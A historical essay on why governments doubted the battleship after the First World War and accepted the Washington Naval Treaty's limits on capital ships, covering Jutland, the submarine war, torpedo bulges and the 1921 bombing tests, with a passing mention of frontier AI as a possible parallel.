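# Doubts about the battleship after 1918 and the acceptance of limits on capital ships

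## The capital ship, the post-war building race and the Washington treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies, above all their capital ships. Capital ships, the largest and most heavily gunned warships of the period, were battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers carried battleship guns but gave up some armour for speed. With a few exceptions, the five governments agreed to lay down no new capital ships for ten years. The three largest naval powers also agreed to scrap many of their existing ships and to keep their fleets in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The five governments signed the treaty just over three years after the First World War, when many sailors, airmen and politicians doubted that the battleship still decided wars at sea.

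### What a capital ship cost and why navies counted them

For ships built in future, the negotiators defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. The tonnage threshold was far below the size of the capital ships of the time. HMS Hood, Britain's newest battlecruiser, displaced 41,200 tons, and the eight ships that the Admiralty (the department that ran the Royal Navy) hoped to build after the war would have displaced about 48,000 tons each.

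Those eight ships would have cost some £75 million over five years, according to *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993), a doctoral dissertation on Britain's part in the Washington conference. That is a little over £9 million a ship, when the navy's whole budget for 1921–22 was about £82 million. There would also have been costs ashore, because the new designs were 112 feet wide and none of the royal dockyards could handle a ship wider than 100 feet.

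A capital ship served for about twenty years, so a government that ordered one in 1921 had to predict what naval war would be like in the early 1940s. Admiral David Beatty, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the Royal Navy, based his case for new construction on the premise that a new battleship would remain the predominant weapon at sea for its whole service life.

The argument for making the bet came largely from Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer who published *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* in 1890. Mahan held that seaborne trade was an irreplaceable source of wealth, and that the main prize in a naval war was command of the sea, meaning the ability to use the sea routes and deny them to an enemy. He argued that a navy should win command by concentrating its battleships in a single superior fleet and destroying the enemy's fleet or shutting it up in port.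 The enemy's merchant ships would have to stay in harbour or face capture. A rival French school wanted to attack merchant shipping directly. Mahan thought such raiding useful as a secondary operation but "a most dangerous delusion" as a way to win a war, because a navy that scattered its ships to hunt merchantmen would lose them piecemeal to the enemy's main force.

If Mahan was right, a count of capital ships was a fair measure of sea power, and governments used it as one. In March 1920 Walter Long, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, told the House of Commons that Britain would keep to a one-power standard, under which its navy should not be inferior to any other single power's. Gamble explains that in practice this meant comparing the number of capital ships in full commission.

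Mahan also thought that new inventions changed tactics, sometimes completely, but not the principles of strategy. The battle fleet had remained dominant after steam replaced sail. After 1918 the dispute was over whether the submarine and the aeroplane were another change of that kind or undermined the battle fleet itself.

### Three building programmes

The war removed the German fleet, which Britain had been building ships to counter. The fleet was interned at Scapa Flow, a British base in Scotland, where its own crews sank most of it on 21 June 1919. Only Britain, the United States and Japan could still build large fleets, and all three had fought on the same side. Britain and Japan had been formal allies since 1902.

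The United States had the largest programme. Congress had approved sixteen capital ships in 1916, and work on them continued after the armistice. President Woodrow Wilson wanted more. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes a 1919 proposal for over fifty additional first-line vessels, which would have made the American fleet larger than the British. The proposal failed with the rest of Wilson's agenda in the 1920 elections. The sixteen ships remained in the programme, but in the autumn of 1921 Warren Harding's new administration still had only part of the money to finish them.

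Japan was building towards an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Admiral John Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet in the war and toured the Empire in 1919 to advise on its defence, passed on reports that Japan meant to have it ready by 1924.

Britain was hardly building at all. It had cancelled Hood's three sister ships shortly after the armistice. On 15 August 1919 the cabinet told the armed services to assume that the Empire would fight no great war for ten years, and it ruled out new naval construction. The Admiralty spent the next two years trying to reverse that decision. In July 1920 Beatty asked for four capital ships in 1921 and four more in 1922, and in November the Admiralty backed the request with a forecast of how the three fleets would stand in 1924–25:

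| Capital ships in 1924–25 | Britain, no new ships | Britain, with its programme | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed after Jutland, over 40,000 tons | 1 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Others with guns of 14 inches or more | 13 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| Others with smaller guns | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Naval architects had drawn lessons about armour and underwater protection from Jutland, the one great encounter between the British and German battle fleets, in 1916. Beatty argued that Hood had set a new standard, as HMS Dreadnought had done before the war, so the number of ships that incorporated those lessons now mattered more than the total. By that measure, shown in the top row, Britain came third, with a single ship. The forecast came from a department asking for money, and it assumed that the Americans and the Japanese would finish the ships they had planned. Still, when a cabinet committee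 examined the question that winter, no witness disputed the Admiralty's claim that Britain needed four new ships to stay level with the United States.

On 20 July 1921 the cabinet gave way in part, authorising the first four ships despite the Chancellor of the Exchequer's warnings about the expense. It never authorised the other four as a real programme, but on 1 November it accepted Winston Churchill's idea that its delegates at Washington could announce a "paper programme" of capital ships as a bargaining counter.

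### From the armistice to the signature

Britain first tried for a naval understanding with the United States in the autumn of 1919, when Lord Grey, a former foreign secretary, went to Washington. President Wilson was too ill to see him, and Grey achieved nothing.

In the American Senate, William Borah, a Republican from Idaho, then tried to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's appropriations, and introduced a resolution directing the president to call a conference on arms limitation. Harding, who took office in March 1921, resisted at first. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he wavered as popular support for disarmament grew, and gave in to a modified version that both houses passed. By 22 June 1921 the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, had told the prime ministers of the Empire that the Senate had authorised Harding to discuss disarmament with Britain and Japan.

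By then the British government had been considering its own conference on the Pacific, and the future of the Anglo-Japanese alliance was dividing the Empire. Harding's first invitation, on 10 July 1921, covered both arms limitation and the Pacific. He sent the formal invitation on 11 August.

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. At the first session Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, presented a complete plan that only eleven people had seen. Hughes proposed that the powers abandon every capital ship they were building or planning, scrap many older ones and build no more for ten years. The United States would give up thirty ships totalling almost 850,000 tons. Afterwards the United States and Britain could each have up to 500,000 tons of capital ships, and Japan up to 300,000. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, accepted the plan in principle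 three days later, with reservations about cruisers, submarines and the schedule for replacing old ships.

Japan was harder to satisfy because its naval planners doubted that three-fifths of the American strength would be enough in the battle both navies expected if war came in the Pacific. In return for accepting the ratio, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, asked for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific islands. Without forward bases to resupply it, an American fleet would be weaker after crossing the ocean, and Japan's lower ratio would matter less. The Americans and the British agreed to a modified form of the freeze. On 13 December the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed a separate treaty on their Pacific islands, which was to replace the Anglo-Japanese alliance. The five powers signed the naval treaty on 6 February 1922. The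 American Senate approved it on 29 March, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, but it took effect only on 17 August 1923, when all five had deposited their ratifications.

### The terms

The final ceilings were slightly higher than those Hughes had proposed. The figures below come from the official British text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924).

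| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling for replacement capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

At first, the fleets matched the 5:5:3 ratio only on paper. Britain started with about 580,000 tons against 500,000 for the United States, because its ships were older and more numerous. The treaty's replacement schedules would have brought the British, American and Japanese fleets to fifteen, fifteen and nine ships by 1942.

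No power was to lay down a new capital ship until November 1931, ten years after Hughes's speech. As exceptions to this building holiday, Britain could build two new ships immediately, provided it scrapped four older ones when the new ships were complete, and France and Italy could begin some new tonnage from 1927. The United States could finish two ships already under construction, and Japan kept its new battleship Mutsu, which Hughes had wanted to scrap. Any power could replace a ship lost by accident. After the holiday, a power could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion. No new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches, which ruled out the 48,000-ton ships that the British cabinet had approved the previous July.

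Scrapping meant sinking a ship, breaking it up or turning it into a target. The owner had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the ship useless for war, partly by removing its guns and ammunition, and eighteen months to finish scrapping it. Not counting ships due to be scrapped later as replacements arrived, the United States gave up fifteen completed ships and thirteen unfinished ones. Britain gave up twenty completed ships and four that it was building or planning. Japan gave up ten completed ships, six unfinished ones and eight that it had not yet laid down.

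By the count in the treaty's schedules, the United States and Britain would each have three ships of post-Jutland design in 1925, and Japan two. The Admiralty had forecast twelve, one and eight respectively. The treaty count is looser, since it includes ships well under 40,000 tons, but the contrast is still clear.

The treaty powers could rebuild the capital ships they kept only to protect them against aircraft and submarines. They could add deck armour or bulges (outer compartments that absorb the blast of a torpedo), but no more than 3,000 tons to each ship. France and Italy had somewhat more freedom to rebuild theirs.

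The treaty limited aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons, but each power could have two of up to 33,000 tons and could convert them from capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap. All other warships were limited to 10,000 tons, and those laid down after the treaty could carry no gun larger than 8 inches. The treaty set no limit on the number or total tonnage of these auxiliary vessels (cruisers, destroyers and submarines).

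In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in listed Pacific island territories, or to enlarge existing ones. Hawaii, Australia and New Zealand were exempt. Singapore, where Britain planned a major base, was also exempt because the restrictions on Britain applied only east of the 110th meridian.

The powers relied on one another's reports to verify compliance with the treaty. Each had to disclose the dates, displacement and main dimensions of any replacement ship, and the treaty did not provide for inspectors. Capital ships suited this arrangement. Admiral Ernle Chatfield, who drafted the Admiralty's proposals for the conference, had rejected limits on budgets, manpower and displacement as too easy to evade, and chose to limit the number of capital ships because he thought this would be easiest to enforce.

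The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936. Any power could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, which it had to do by the end of 1934 if the treaty was to end on that date. The negotiators also provided for a conference after eight years to consider changes in the light of "possible technical and scientific developments", so they did not assume that the weapons of 1922 would keep their value.

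How much a government gives up by forgoing a capital ship depends on how valuable it expects the ship to be. If Mahan and Beatty were right, Britain surrendered the foundation of its power when it accepted equality with the United States. But if aircraft and submarines were about to make the battleship obsolete, it gave up expensive ships that might have become useless before they were old. Gamble thinks the British cabinet had lost faith in the battleship and that this helps explain why it accepted the treaty, though he acknowledges that most historians of the conference put more weight on Britain's lack of money. The disagreement affects how far the treaty can serve as a precedent for limiting other technologies, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because doubt about the battleship may have made it easier to limit.

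## The case against the battleship after Jutland and the submarine war, and the navies' reply

After 1918, critics claimed, often in the same letter to a newspaper, that cheaper weapons could sink the battleship, that it was not worth its cost, and that something else now did its job. A government could accept one of these claims and reject the others. Submarines sank thousands of merchant ships during the war, but nobody concluded that merchant ships were obsolete. A poor country might find battleships too expensive even if nothing could replace them. In a dispute that a newspaper set out in *Battleship or Submarine?* (1921), Captain Alfred Dewar, who had served on the wartime naval staff, accused the retired admiral Sir Percy Scott of confusing whether Britain could afford battleships with whether submarines could replace them.

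### Jutland

In 1914 the officers of the Royal Navy expected a second Trafalgar. According to Gamble, the Admiralty's planners had put defeating the German battle fleet first and regarded the destruction of German commerce as "a subsidiary question" until that was done. But mines and torpedoes had already limited what battleships could safely do, and the Admiralty gave up the traditional close blockade of the enemy's coast. In 1912 it planned to watch for the Germans with a line of cruisers about 170 miles out, and in 1914 it fell back to a distant blockade. Minefields and small ships closed the English Channel. The Grand Fleet closed the wider gap between Scotland and Norway with most of Britain's dreadnoughts, the all-big-gun battleships that had followed HMS Dreadnought. The weaker German High Seas Fleet would not fight for that gap at such odds, so it tried to catch isolated parts of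 the British fleet.

The two main fleets met only once, off Denmark on 31 May and 1 June 1916. Gamble gives these figures for the forces and the losses, to which one should add a squadron of older battleships on the German side:

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleships | 28 | 16 |
| Battlecruisers | 9 | 5 |
| Cruisers | 34 | 11 |
| Destroyers | 78 | 61 |
| Ships lost | 14 | 11 |
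| Tonnage lost | 112,000 | 62,000 |

Beatty, who then commanded the British battlecruisers, chased the German ones south until he met the main German fleet. He turned north and drew it towards Jellicoe, who placed the Grand Fleet's battleships across its path. Their fire forced the German commander, Admiral Reinhard Scheer, to retreat, and he sent his destroyers to cover the retreat with a torpedo attack. At about 7:30 p.m. Jellicoe turned his battleships away from the torpedoes. The fleets drew apart, and during the night the German ships passed through the British lines on their way home.

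Jellicoe later defended this caution in *The Grand Fleet, 1914–16*. He wrote that "the element of chance enters very largely into torpedo warfare", and that he had expected the Germans to bring many more destroyers than he could, though on the day he had more. He also thought that Britain and its allies depended on the Grand Fleet for their survival, while Germany could lose its fleet and fight on. So he would not gamble his fleet for a more complete victory.

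Jutland hurt the battleship's reputation partly because small vessels, each costing a fraction of a battleship, had made the strongest fleet in the world turn away, and partly because three British battlecruisers had blown up under shellfire. Gamble blames a design fault that let German shells set off the ammunition below the gun turrets, and adds that the Germans had found and corrected a similar fault earlier in the war. Defenders of the capital ship drew a different lesson. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in the mid-1920s argued that at most two salvos had destroyed each ship, so the heavy gun was still the deadliest weapon at sea. This is a good argument for the gun, but it also suggests that capital ships were vulnerable to heavy guns.

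The Admiralty's first announcement was mostly a list of British losses, and the *Daily News* admitted "defeat". Captain Herbert Richmond, one of the navy's most original thinkers, wrote in his diary: "We have engaged an inferior force & got the worst of it." The Kaiser claimed a great victory.

Jutland could be called a British success because it had changed nothing at sea. Yates (1998) points out in *The Jutland controversy* that the surviving British ships were ready to sail again within 24 hours, while some of the German ones were unfit for five months. The Grand Fleet still held the exit from the North Sea, and the blockade of Germany continued. Mahan had allowed for this outcome, but the British public had expected the fleet to sink the enemy, and by that standard Jutland was a failure.

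### The quarrel over the record

After the war the argument moved to who was to blame. Jellicoe published his book in February 1919. Carlyon Bellairs, an MP and former naval officer, replied with *The Battle of Jutland: The Sowing and the Reaping*. He thought Britain had not thrown away so great an opportunity since its quarrel with the American colonies, and he listed eleven faults, including the turn away from the destroyers. Other critics blamed Beatty for failing to tell Jellicoe where the Germans were.

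Bellairs attacked the admirals, accusing Jellicoe of "a narrow conformity to defensive tactics which could never achieve victory". If a bolder admiral could have won with the same battleships, the ships were not at fault, so Bellairs's book is better evidence for the battleship than against it.

The Admiralty made the quarrel worse by mishandling its own account. In January 1919 Admiral Rosslyn Wemyss, then First Sea Lord, appointed Captain J. E. T. Harper to compile a plain chronological record of the battle. Harper submitted it on 24 October, and five days later Long promised the House of Commons that the government would publish it. Beatty succeeded Wemyss on 1 November. He disputed Harper's charting of the ships, thought the record too hard on the battlecruisers and ordered changes. Long told Harper to undo them. A compromise version was ready for the printers by May 1920, but Jellicoe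 objected to it and to a preface that Beatty had wanted and the Admiralty board had approved.

In August the publishers of the official naval history asked Long to withhold the record because it would damage their sales. Long and Beatty agreed to pass it to the official historian, Sir Julian Corbett, as material for his book. Beatty also commissioned a new study from the brothers Alfred and Kenneth Dewar. In November and December 1920 members of Parliament repeatedly demanded to know why the government had suppressed Harper's work.

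Yates thinks there would probably have been no Jutland controversy without Beatty, because most of the navy had accepted by 1919 that it could do nothing to change the result. Gamble says the controversy helped weaken the government's faith in the battleship. It probably did so by making the navy's expert opinion harder to trust, since Harper's charts had no bearing on whether a torpedo could sink a battleship. Beatty was the government's chief adviser on the value of new capital ships, and he was asking for eight of them while the press accused him of doctoring the history of Jutland.

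### The submarine war on trade

Jutland also helped bring about the submarine campaign of 1917. After the battle Scheer told the Kaiser that he had little hope of catching and destroying an isolated part of the Grand Fleet. He recommended a return to unrestricted submarine warfare, in which U-boats attacked merchant ships without warning. Germany had tried this in 1915 and drawn back for fear of bringing the United States into the war. Germany resumed it in February 1917.

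The Allies and neutrals had lost 171 merchant ships of 370,000 tons in January. In February they lost 234 ships of 500,000 tons, and in April submarines sank 373 ships of 870,000 tons and damaged another 300,000 tons. The number of neutral ships calling at Allied ports fell by a quarter. Britain produced less than 70 per cent of its food. In June Jellicoe, who had left the Grand Fleet to become First Sea Lord, told ministers that Britain would not have enough shipping to continue the war the following year. The Grand Fleet had controlled the surface of the North Sea throughout, as Mahan recommended, but the country was still in danger of losing the war at sea.

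Rear-Admiral Sydney Hall, who had run the submarine service for much of the war, based his case on this experience in articles for *The Times* in December 1920. He quoted a 1910 Admiralty memorandum, which had warned that the real danger to Britain was the interruption of its trade, not invasion, and Jellicoe's opinion that the campaign of 1917–18 had brought the British people "closer to ruin than we had been for 200 years". Hall predicted that future submarines would have a much longer range and carry guns that could sink merchant ships. He argued that capital ships could "do nothing to assist in the protection of trade" in any war he could foresee.

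Hall could make this argument without claiming that a submarine could sink a battleship, because even an unsinkable battleship would be a poor purchase if it could not protect the trade on which the country depended. Charles Domville-Fife, a former officer with experience of anti-submarine warfare, also predicted large cruising submarines, and groups of them attacking a single ship from several directions. But he expected navies to keep their battleships and guard them permanently with destroyers.

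The navy's best answer to the U-boat was convoy, in which merchant ships sailed in groups under escort. The Admiralty had resisted it, arguing that a convoy could go no faster than its slowest ship, that merchant captains could not keep formation, that the arrivals would congest the ports, and that there were too few escorts. Commander Reginald Henderson then found that official statistics had greatly exaggerated the task. The official figure was about 5,000 ships a week using British ports, but most were small coastal vessels, and perhaps 300 were ocean-going ships that needed protection. The American declaration of war in April promised more escorts. Beatty persuaded Jellicoe to try convoys on the Scandinavian route, where a quarter of the ships had not been getting through, and losses there dropped sharply. Once the Admiralty adopted convoy generally, losses to U-boats steadily fell.

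The success of convoys disproved the claim that submarines could win a war by themselves. It was weaker evidence for the battleship, because the escorts were mostly destroyers and other small ships. The Grand Fleet had taken 78 destroyers to Jutland to protect its big ships and attack the enemy's, and the merchant convoys lacked destroyers. To answer Hall, a defender of the battleship had to explain why the small ships needed large ones to support them.

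Dewar, replying to Scott, who wanted to rely on submarines, imagined that Britain had entered the war with nothing else. He argued that enemy cruisers would have swept away its merchant ships within a month, as British cruisers had swept away Germany's in a week. The enemy would also have built destroyers, aircraft and minelayers to sink the submarines. Britain would then have needed cruisers to deal with the destroyers, then something stronger to deal with the enemy's cruisers, and so on up to the dreadnought or whatever other surface ship had the greatest fighting power. In the real war, many kinds of small craft had protected British trade, but with the Grand Fleet's battleships "as a great bulwark" behind them.

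This is a strong reply to anyone who wanted one navy to give up battleships while its rivals kept theirs. It is much weaker against a proposal that all navies give them up together, because the top of Dewar's ladder is the strongest ship that anyone has. The U.S. Naval Institute's article defended the battleship but conceded that the navies' relative strength would stay the same if they all lost their battleships at once and kept to the treaty ratios in other ships as well.

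### Torpedoes and bulges

Scott had done more than anyone to modernise British naval gunnery, which made him an awkward opponent for the defenders of the big gun. In 1914, before the war, he wrote to *The Times* that the submarine and the aeroplane had driven the battleship from the sea. After the war he wrote that he had thought the battleship dead before the war and thought it "more dead now". By February 1921 *The Times* had published that winter's correspondence as a shilling pamphlet, *Future of Navies: Great Ships or —?*. The Spectator (1921) noted that five admirals were the chief debaters.

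Scott based his case partly on how both sides had used their battleships. He said they had kept them in harbour for most of four years and surrounded them with destroyers whenever they went out, as if they were made of glass. Submarines had not sunk more of them, he argued, because the British ones carried dud torpedoes and the German ones dud officers. He thought a competent enemy would have entered the poorly defended anchorage at Scapa Flow in 1914 and sunk the fleet there. *Battleship Controversy* (1921), in the Taranaki Daily News, summarised a letter in which Scott wrote that the Kaiser would have had Windsor Castle as a country address if he had spent the price of one dreadnought on submarines. In the same letter Scott said he had refused to appear before the government's committee on the question because he took its invitation for an attempt to muzzle him.

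Dewar answered that in four years of war submarines had sunk half a dozen old battleships, but that the number of modern ones sunk was "nil".

The figure is correct but narrower than it sounds. HMS Audacious, a modern dreadnought, sank off the Irish coast in October 1914 after striking a German mine, and a torpedo damages a hull in much the same way. Both fleets also kept their best ships away from submarines, so the submarines had few chances to sink them. The Spectator described the position fairly in November 1921. It said that capital ships had stayed at sea thanks largely to their destroyers, but that nobody could say with confidence how they would fare in a war with more submarines and, above all, more aircraft. The magazine thought that everyone had doubts about the type, yet no one would take the responsibility of scrapping it.

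The navies' better reply was that they were changing their ships to withstand torpedoes. A torpedo is most dangerous when it explodes against the plating that keeps water out of the engine rooms and magazines. A bulge, a long hollow structure on the outside of the hull below the waterline, makes the torpedo explode some feet further out. The explosion tears open the thin outer skin, and its gases expand into the space behind and lose much of their pressure. Inner partitions, and in some designs a layer of water or sealed steel tubes, catch fragments and spread the remaining blast over a wide area. The hull proper may bend or leak, but it is far less likely to burst. Most of the flooding stays in the bulge, outside the spaces the ship needs to float and fight. A bulge makes the ship wider and usually slower, and it gives no protection against a mine that explodes under the keel.

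The war provided a rough comparison between old British cruisers of the same class with and without bulges. HMS Hawke had none when a U-boat hit it with a single torpedo in October 1914. It sank within minutes, and more than 500 men died. The Admiralty later fitted bulges to four ships of the class. German submarines torpedoed three of them, Edgar, Grafton and Endymion, in 1917 and 1918, and all three stayed afloat. Three hits are not many, and much depends on where a torpedo strikes, but the ships were similar enough for the difference to be some evidence that bulges worked.

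The U.S. Naval Institute's article also cited two monitors, slow ships for bombarding the coast. German destroyers hit HMS Terror, of 8,000 tons, with three torpedoes in succession, and it still reached port under its own steam. A remote-controlled motor boat carrying 500 pounds of explosive struck HMS Erebus amidships, and the hull inside the bulge did not leak. According to the article, the enemy torpedoed many bulged ships during the war and sank none.

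Scott thought that the projectile would always beat the defence in the end. In January 1921, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Naval Controversy* (1921), he saw no reason why someone could not develop a torpedo that no battleship could withstand. Such a torpedo would be hard to carry. In 1918 Germany had built a few destroyers for a torpedo 23.6 inches across and weighing more than two tons, and these ships had to displace 2,400 tons, almost as much as a light cruiser. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the 21-inch torpedo was about the largest that ordinary destroyers and submarines could conveniently handle.

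Battleship designers, by contrast, could free weight for protection by accepting a slower ship with fewer guns. Armour and other protection made up about a third of Hood's weight. The same author calculated that a 35,000-ton battleship with six 16-inch guns and a speed of 20 knots could devote 15,000 tons to protection, or about 43 per cent. He did not claim that such a ship would be unsinkable, and it would have been slower than any battleship then in service.

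By 1921 the evidence on torpedoes favoured the battleship, provided it had bulges and an escort. These answered the criticism that it was easy to sink but added to its cost.

### Aircraft before the bombing tests

The case for aircraft rested much more on expectation. No aeroplane had sunk a capital ship during the war. By the armistice the British carrier HMS Argus carried torpedo aircraft, but they had arrived too late to attack anything.

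In September 1919 Admiral John Fisher, who as First Sea Lord had built the original Dreadnought, started a newspaper controversy with a letter to *The Times*. Scott added that the day of the battleship was over and that the money would be better spent on the air service, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Future of the Navy* (1919). Bellairs retorted that Fisher's own policies had caused much of the navy's needless expense. The following month Scott put the price of a battleship at £8 million. The Auckland Star's *Future of the Navy* (1919) reported his proposal to build many aeroplane-carrying ships, which could carry passengers as well as aircraft in peacetime. In December he supported Fisher again and, in the version printed in the Evening Post's *Future Warships* (1919), contrasted the aeroplane's 150 miles an hour with the battleship's fifty, though the fastest capital ships made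 about 36. The comparison also did not show whether an aeroplane could carry a heavy enough bomb out to sea, find a moving ship and hit it.

Scott's preferred replacement for the battleship changed with the occasion, from mainly aircraft in the autumn of 1919 to mainly the submarine by early 1921. Hall wrote about submarines throughout. The critics agreed that the battleship was finished but not on what should succeed it. This was the weakest part of their case, because a navy could not build its fleet around an unspecified replacement.

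The Admiralty's own inquiry was no more rigorous. In the summer of 1919 it set up the Post-War Questions Committee under Rear-Admiral Richard Phillimore. Long told the Commons that the committee would consider the uses and values of the different types of warship in the light of the war (Hansard, 1919). The Admiralty had also meant it to study the likely role of aircraft in attack and defence, but according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the government removed that subject from its instructions. In March 1920 the committee endorsed the battleship's continued predominance after what the same account calls a superficial look at the experience of the war. The review was probably superficial because the Admiralty was nervous about what a thorough study might find.

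A committee that could not examine aircraft could not judge whether they threatened the battleship. Yet the Admiralty did not change its public position. In December 1920 a member of Parliament asked whether its published case for capital ships still held. Hansard's *Capital Ships* records the reply that nothing had happened to change the board's opinion.

### France scraps four hulls

In the summer of 1921 the French government decided to scrap four unfinished battleships. This appeared to be the first time a major naval power had acted on the doubts about the battleship. France had begun five Normandie-class ships before the war, each of 25,000 tons with twelve heavy guns, and suspended work on them soon after it broke out. Officials had since argued over whether to finish them with small changes, redesign them around 18-inch guns or turn them into merchant ships. They now decided to complete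 only the fifth, Béarn, as an aircraft carrier.

Denise, who presented the decision to the Chamber of Deputies for its naval committee, defended it by arguing that heavy ships were too vulnerable to submarines. *The Engineer*, a British journal, argued that the real reason was that France could not spare the money for a squadron of modern capital ships. It estimated that completing all five would have cost £28 million and produced ships inferior to those under construction elsewhere, and it warned readers against drawing "false conclusions of a technical nature" from the French programme. Underwood reprinted the article for American officers in *Professional Notes*.

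Denise's explanation has some merit. The new programme contained 6 cruisers, 24 destroyers and flotilla leaders (large destroyers), and 36 submarines, with the submarines accounting for 504 million francs, more than a third of the total cost. French naval experts had believed in the submarine for decades, and most thought their country's geography suited it. In March 1920 one speaker had told the Chamber that with 250 to 300 submarines France could face the future without misgiving.

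Still, *The Engineer* was probably closer to the truth. France had given up competing with the largest battle fleets almost twenty years earlier because of the cost, long before anyone had seen what submarines could do in a war. It also kept its existing dreadnoughts, which it would have had less reason to do if it was convinced that submarines had made them useless. A government short of money and one that doubted the battleship would both have scrapped the four hulls, so the decision alone is weak evidence for either motive. France may have used the submarine argument mainly to present a cost-saving measure as foresight.

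### Borah's pause and the General Board

The same doubts led Borah to propose that the United States suspend construction for six months while experts worked out, from the lessons of the war, which types of ship were most useful. He put the cost of completing the capital ships of the 1916 programme at $640 million, and in January 1921 he told the Senate that the country should decide what sort of navy it needed before completing them.

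Borah could argue for a six-month delay without proving that the battleship was obsolete. His proposal depended on what a buyer can gain by putting off a costly and irreversible purchase until its worth is clearer. Six months was short compared with a ship's life of twenty years, and the delay would be worthwhile if it offered a fair chance of learning something important and did little harm.

According to the Auckland Star's *Big Ship Status* (1921), Josephus Daniels, the US secretary of the navy, said it would be a fatal mistake to stop work for six months on the six battlecruisers under construction, because the United States had none in service. He also rejected abandoning capital ships in favour of submarines or aircraft.

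The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised Daniels, gave a fuller answer in early February, which the newspaper report *U. S. Told to Proceed with Sea Power Plan* quoted at length. The board had aimed since 1903 at a navy equal to the strongest in the world, and it opposed any pause or agreement that would change the number, type or completion dates of the 1916 ships. It called those ships thoroughly modern and saw no reason to think that submarines or aircraft would seriously reduce their value for many years. It said navies had found an answer to every earlier weapon that threatened the capital ship. If Britain had stopped building, the board argued, it was because it already had a great many ships and was short of money. The board also said the navy could finish the programme and still develop submarines, aircraft and carriers.

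The officers were scornful of bombing. They wrote that it was easy to place a bomb on a ship's deck, explode it from a safe distance and exclaim over the damage, but much harder to drop it there from the air under gunfire and attack by enemy aircraft. This was a reasonable objection to tests on stationary, undefended ships, and defenders of the battleship later used it again.

The rest of the reply largely missed Borah's point. The board warned that it would be "the height of unwisdom" for a sea power to change its practice because of mere theories about untried weapons. But Borah had asked for a delay because the new weapons were uncertain. The board's real answer was its confidence that the experts had nothing to learn that would change the decision, which was the judgment he wanted them to test.

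A majority of the Senate's naval committee sided with the board and called a six-month suspension inadvisable. William King, a Democrat from Utah, complained in a minority report that his colleagues had relied solely on the navy's views. At the end of February the Evening Post's *World's Navies* (1921) reported that President-elect Harding also wanted to continue the building programme without material reductions. Work on the ships went on. A six-month pause ordered in February would still have been in force in July, when American bombers sank the captured German battleship Ostfriesland.

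## The 1921 bombing tests and the sinking of the Ostfriesland

Brigadier General William Mitchell, who had led nearly 1,500 American and Allied aircraft in the St Mihiel offensive of 1918, did most to bring about that bombing. He came home convinced that the United States should merge the Army's and the Navy's aircraft into an independent air force, as Britain had done during the war. To win the argument, he needed a job that only airmen could do. For over a century the Army had defended the American coast out to the range of its shore guns, and the Navy had defended it beyond that. The airmen wanted to take over the outer defence because aeroplanes could reach an enemy fleet far from land. But first, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force explains in *Battleship Trials*, they had to prove that an aeroplane could sink a battleship.

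In 1920 Mitchell told Congress that the Army's airmen could sink any battleship that existed or could be built, according to Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008). In January 1921 he asked a House committee for warships to attack. Daniels, the Navy secretary, replied that he would gladly stand bareheaded on the deck while Mitchell tried. According to a New York Herald report of February 1921, reproduced by NavSource, the Navy argued that an aeroplane could hardly hit a modern battleship that was manoeuvring at full speed, firing back and using its own aircraft, and that a hit would probably not disable the ship. The Navy designed most of the tests that followed to measure damage rather than accuracy.

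The two sides were on better terms in April 1919, when Mitchell appeared before the General Board and, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, everyone agreed that tests were needed to find out how vulnerable surface ships were. The Navy ran its own tests on the old battleship Indiana in the autumn of 1920. Its aircraft dropped dummy bombs to see where they would land, and its men then set off explosives in those places. Captain William Leahy, who directed the gunnery side, concluded that bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship or put it completely out of action. The Navy kept quiet about the tests until a London magazine published photographs of the wreckage in December, and Congress began to ask questions. Members introduced two resolutions urging the Navy to give the Army some targets, and the Navy agreed to joint tests before either came to a vote.

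The United States had already received eleven German warships in the peace settlement, on condition that it destroy or disarm them by 9 August 1921. Alfred Johnson's 1959 memoir, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, dates the plan for using them to December 1920, before Mitchell's appeal to the House committee. Johnson, then a captain, had commanded the Atlantic Fleet's aircraft and directed the flying during the tests. He wrote the memoir to correct what he saw as a legend about Mitchell.

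### The rules

Army and Navy officers met in May 1921 to settle the details of the bombing tests. The Naval History and Heritage Command has published their minutes in *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921). Captain Kurtz, for the Navy, said the main object was to learn about the effect of the explosives rather than tactical methods. His colleague Captain Watts said that a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on the destroyer would sink it at once, and the experiment would lose its value. Mitchell said that once his men got going, "we want to follow up our attacks and push it."

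These aims called for different experiments. An engineer studying how each size of bomb damages a hull should start with the smallest and stop to inspect the ship after each attack. A test of whether an air force could sink a battleship would use all the bombers at once, carrying the heaviest bombs they could. The Navy ran the tests and chose the engineer's method. This suited its ship designers but only partly tested Mitchell's claim to Congress.

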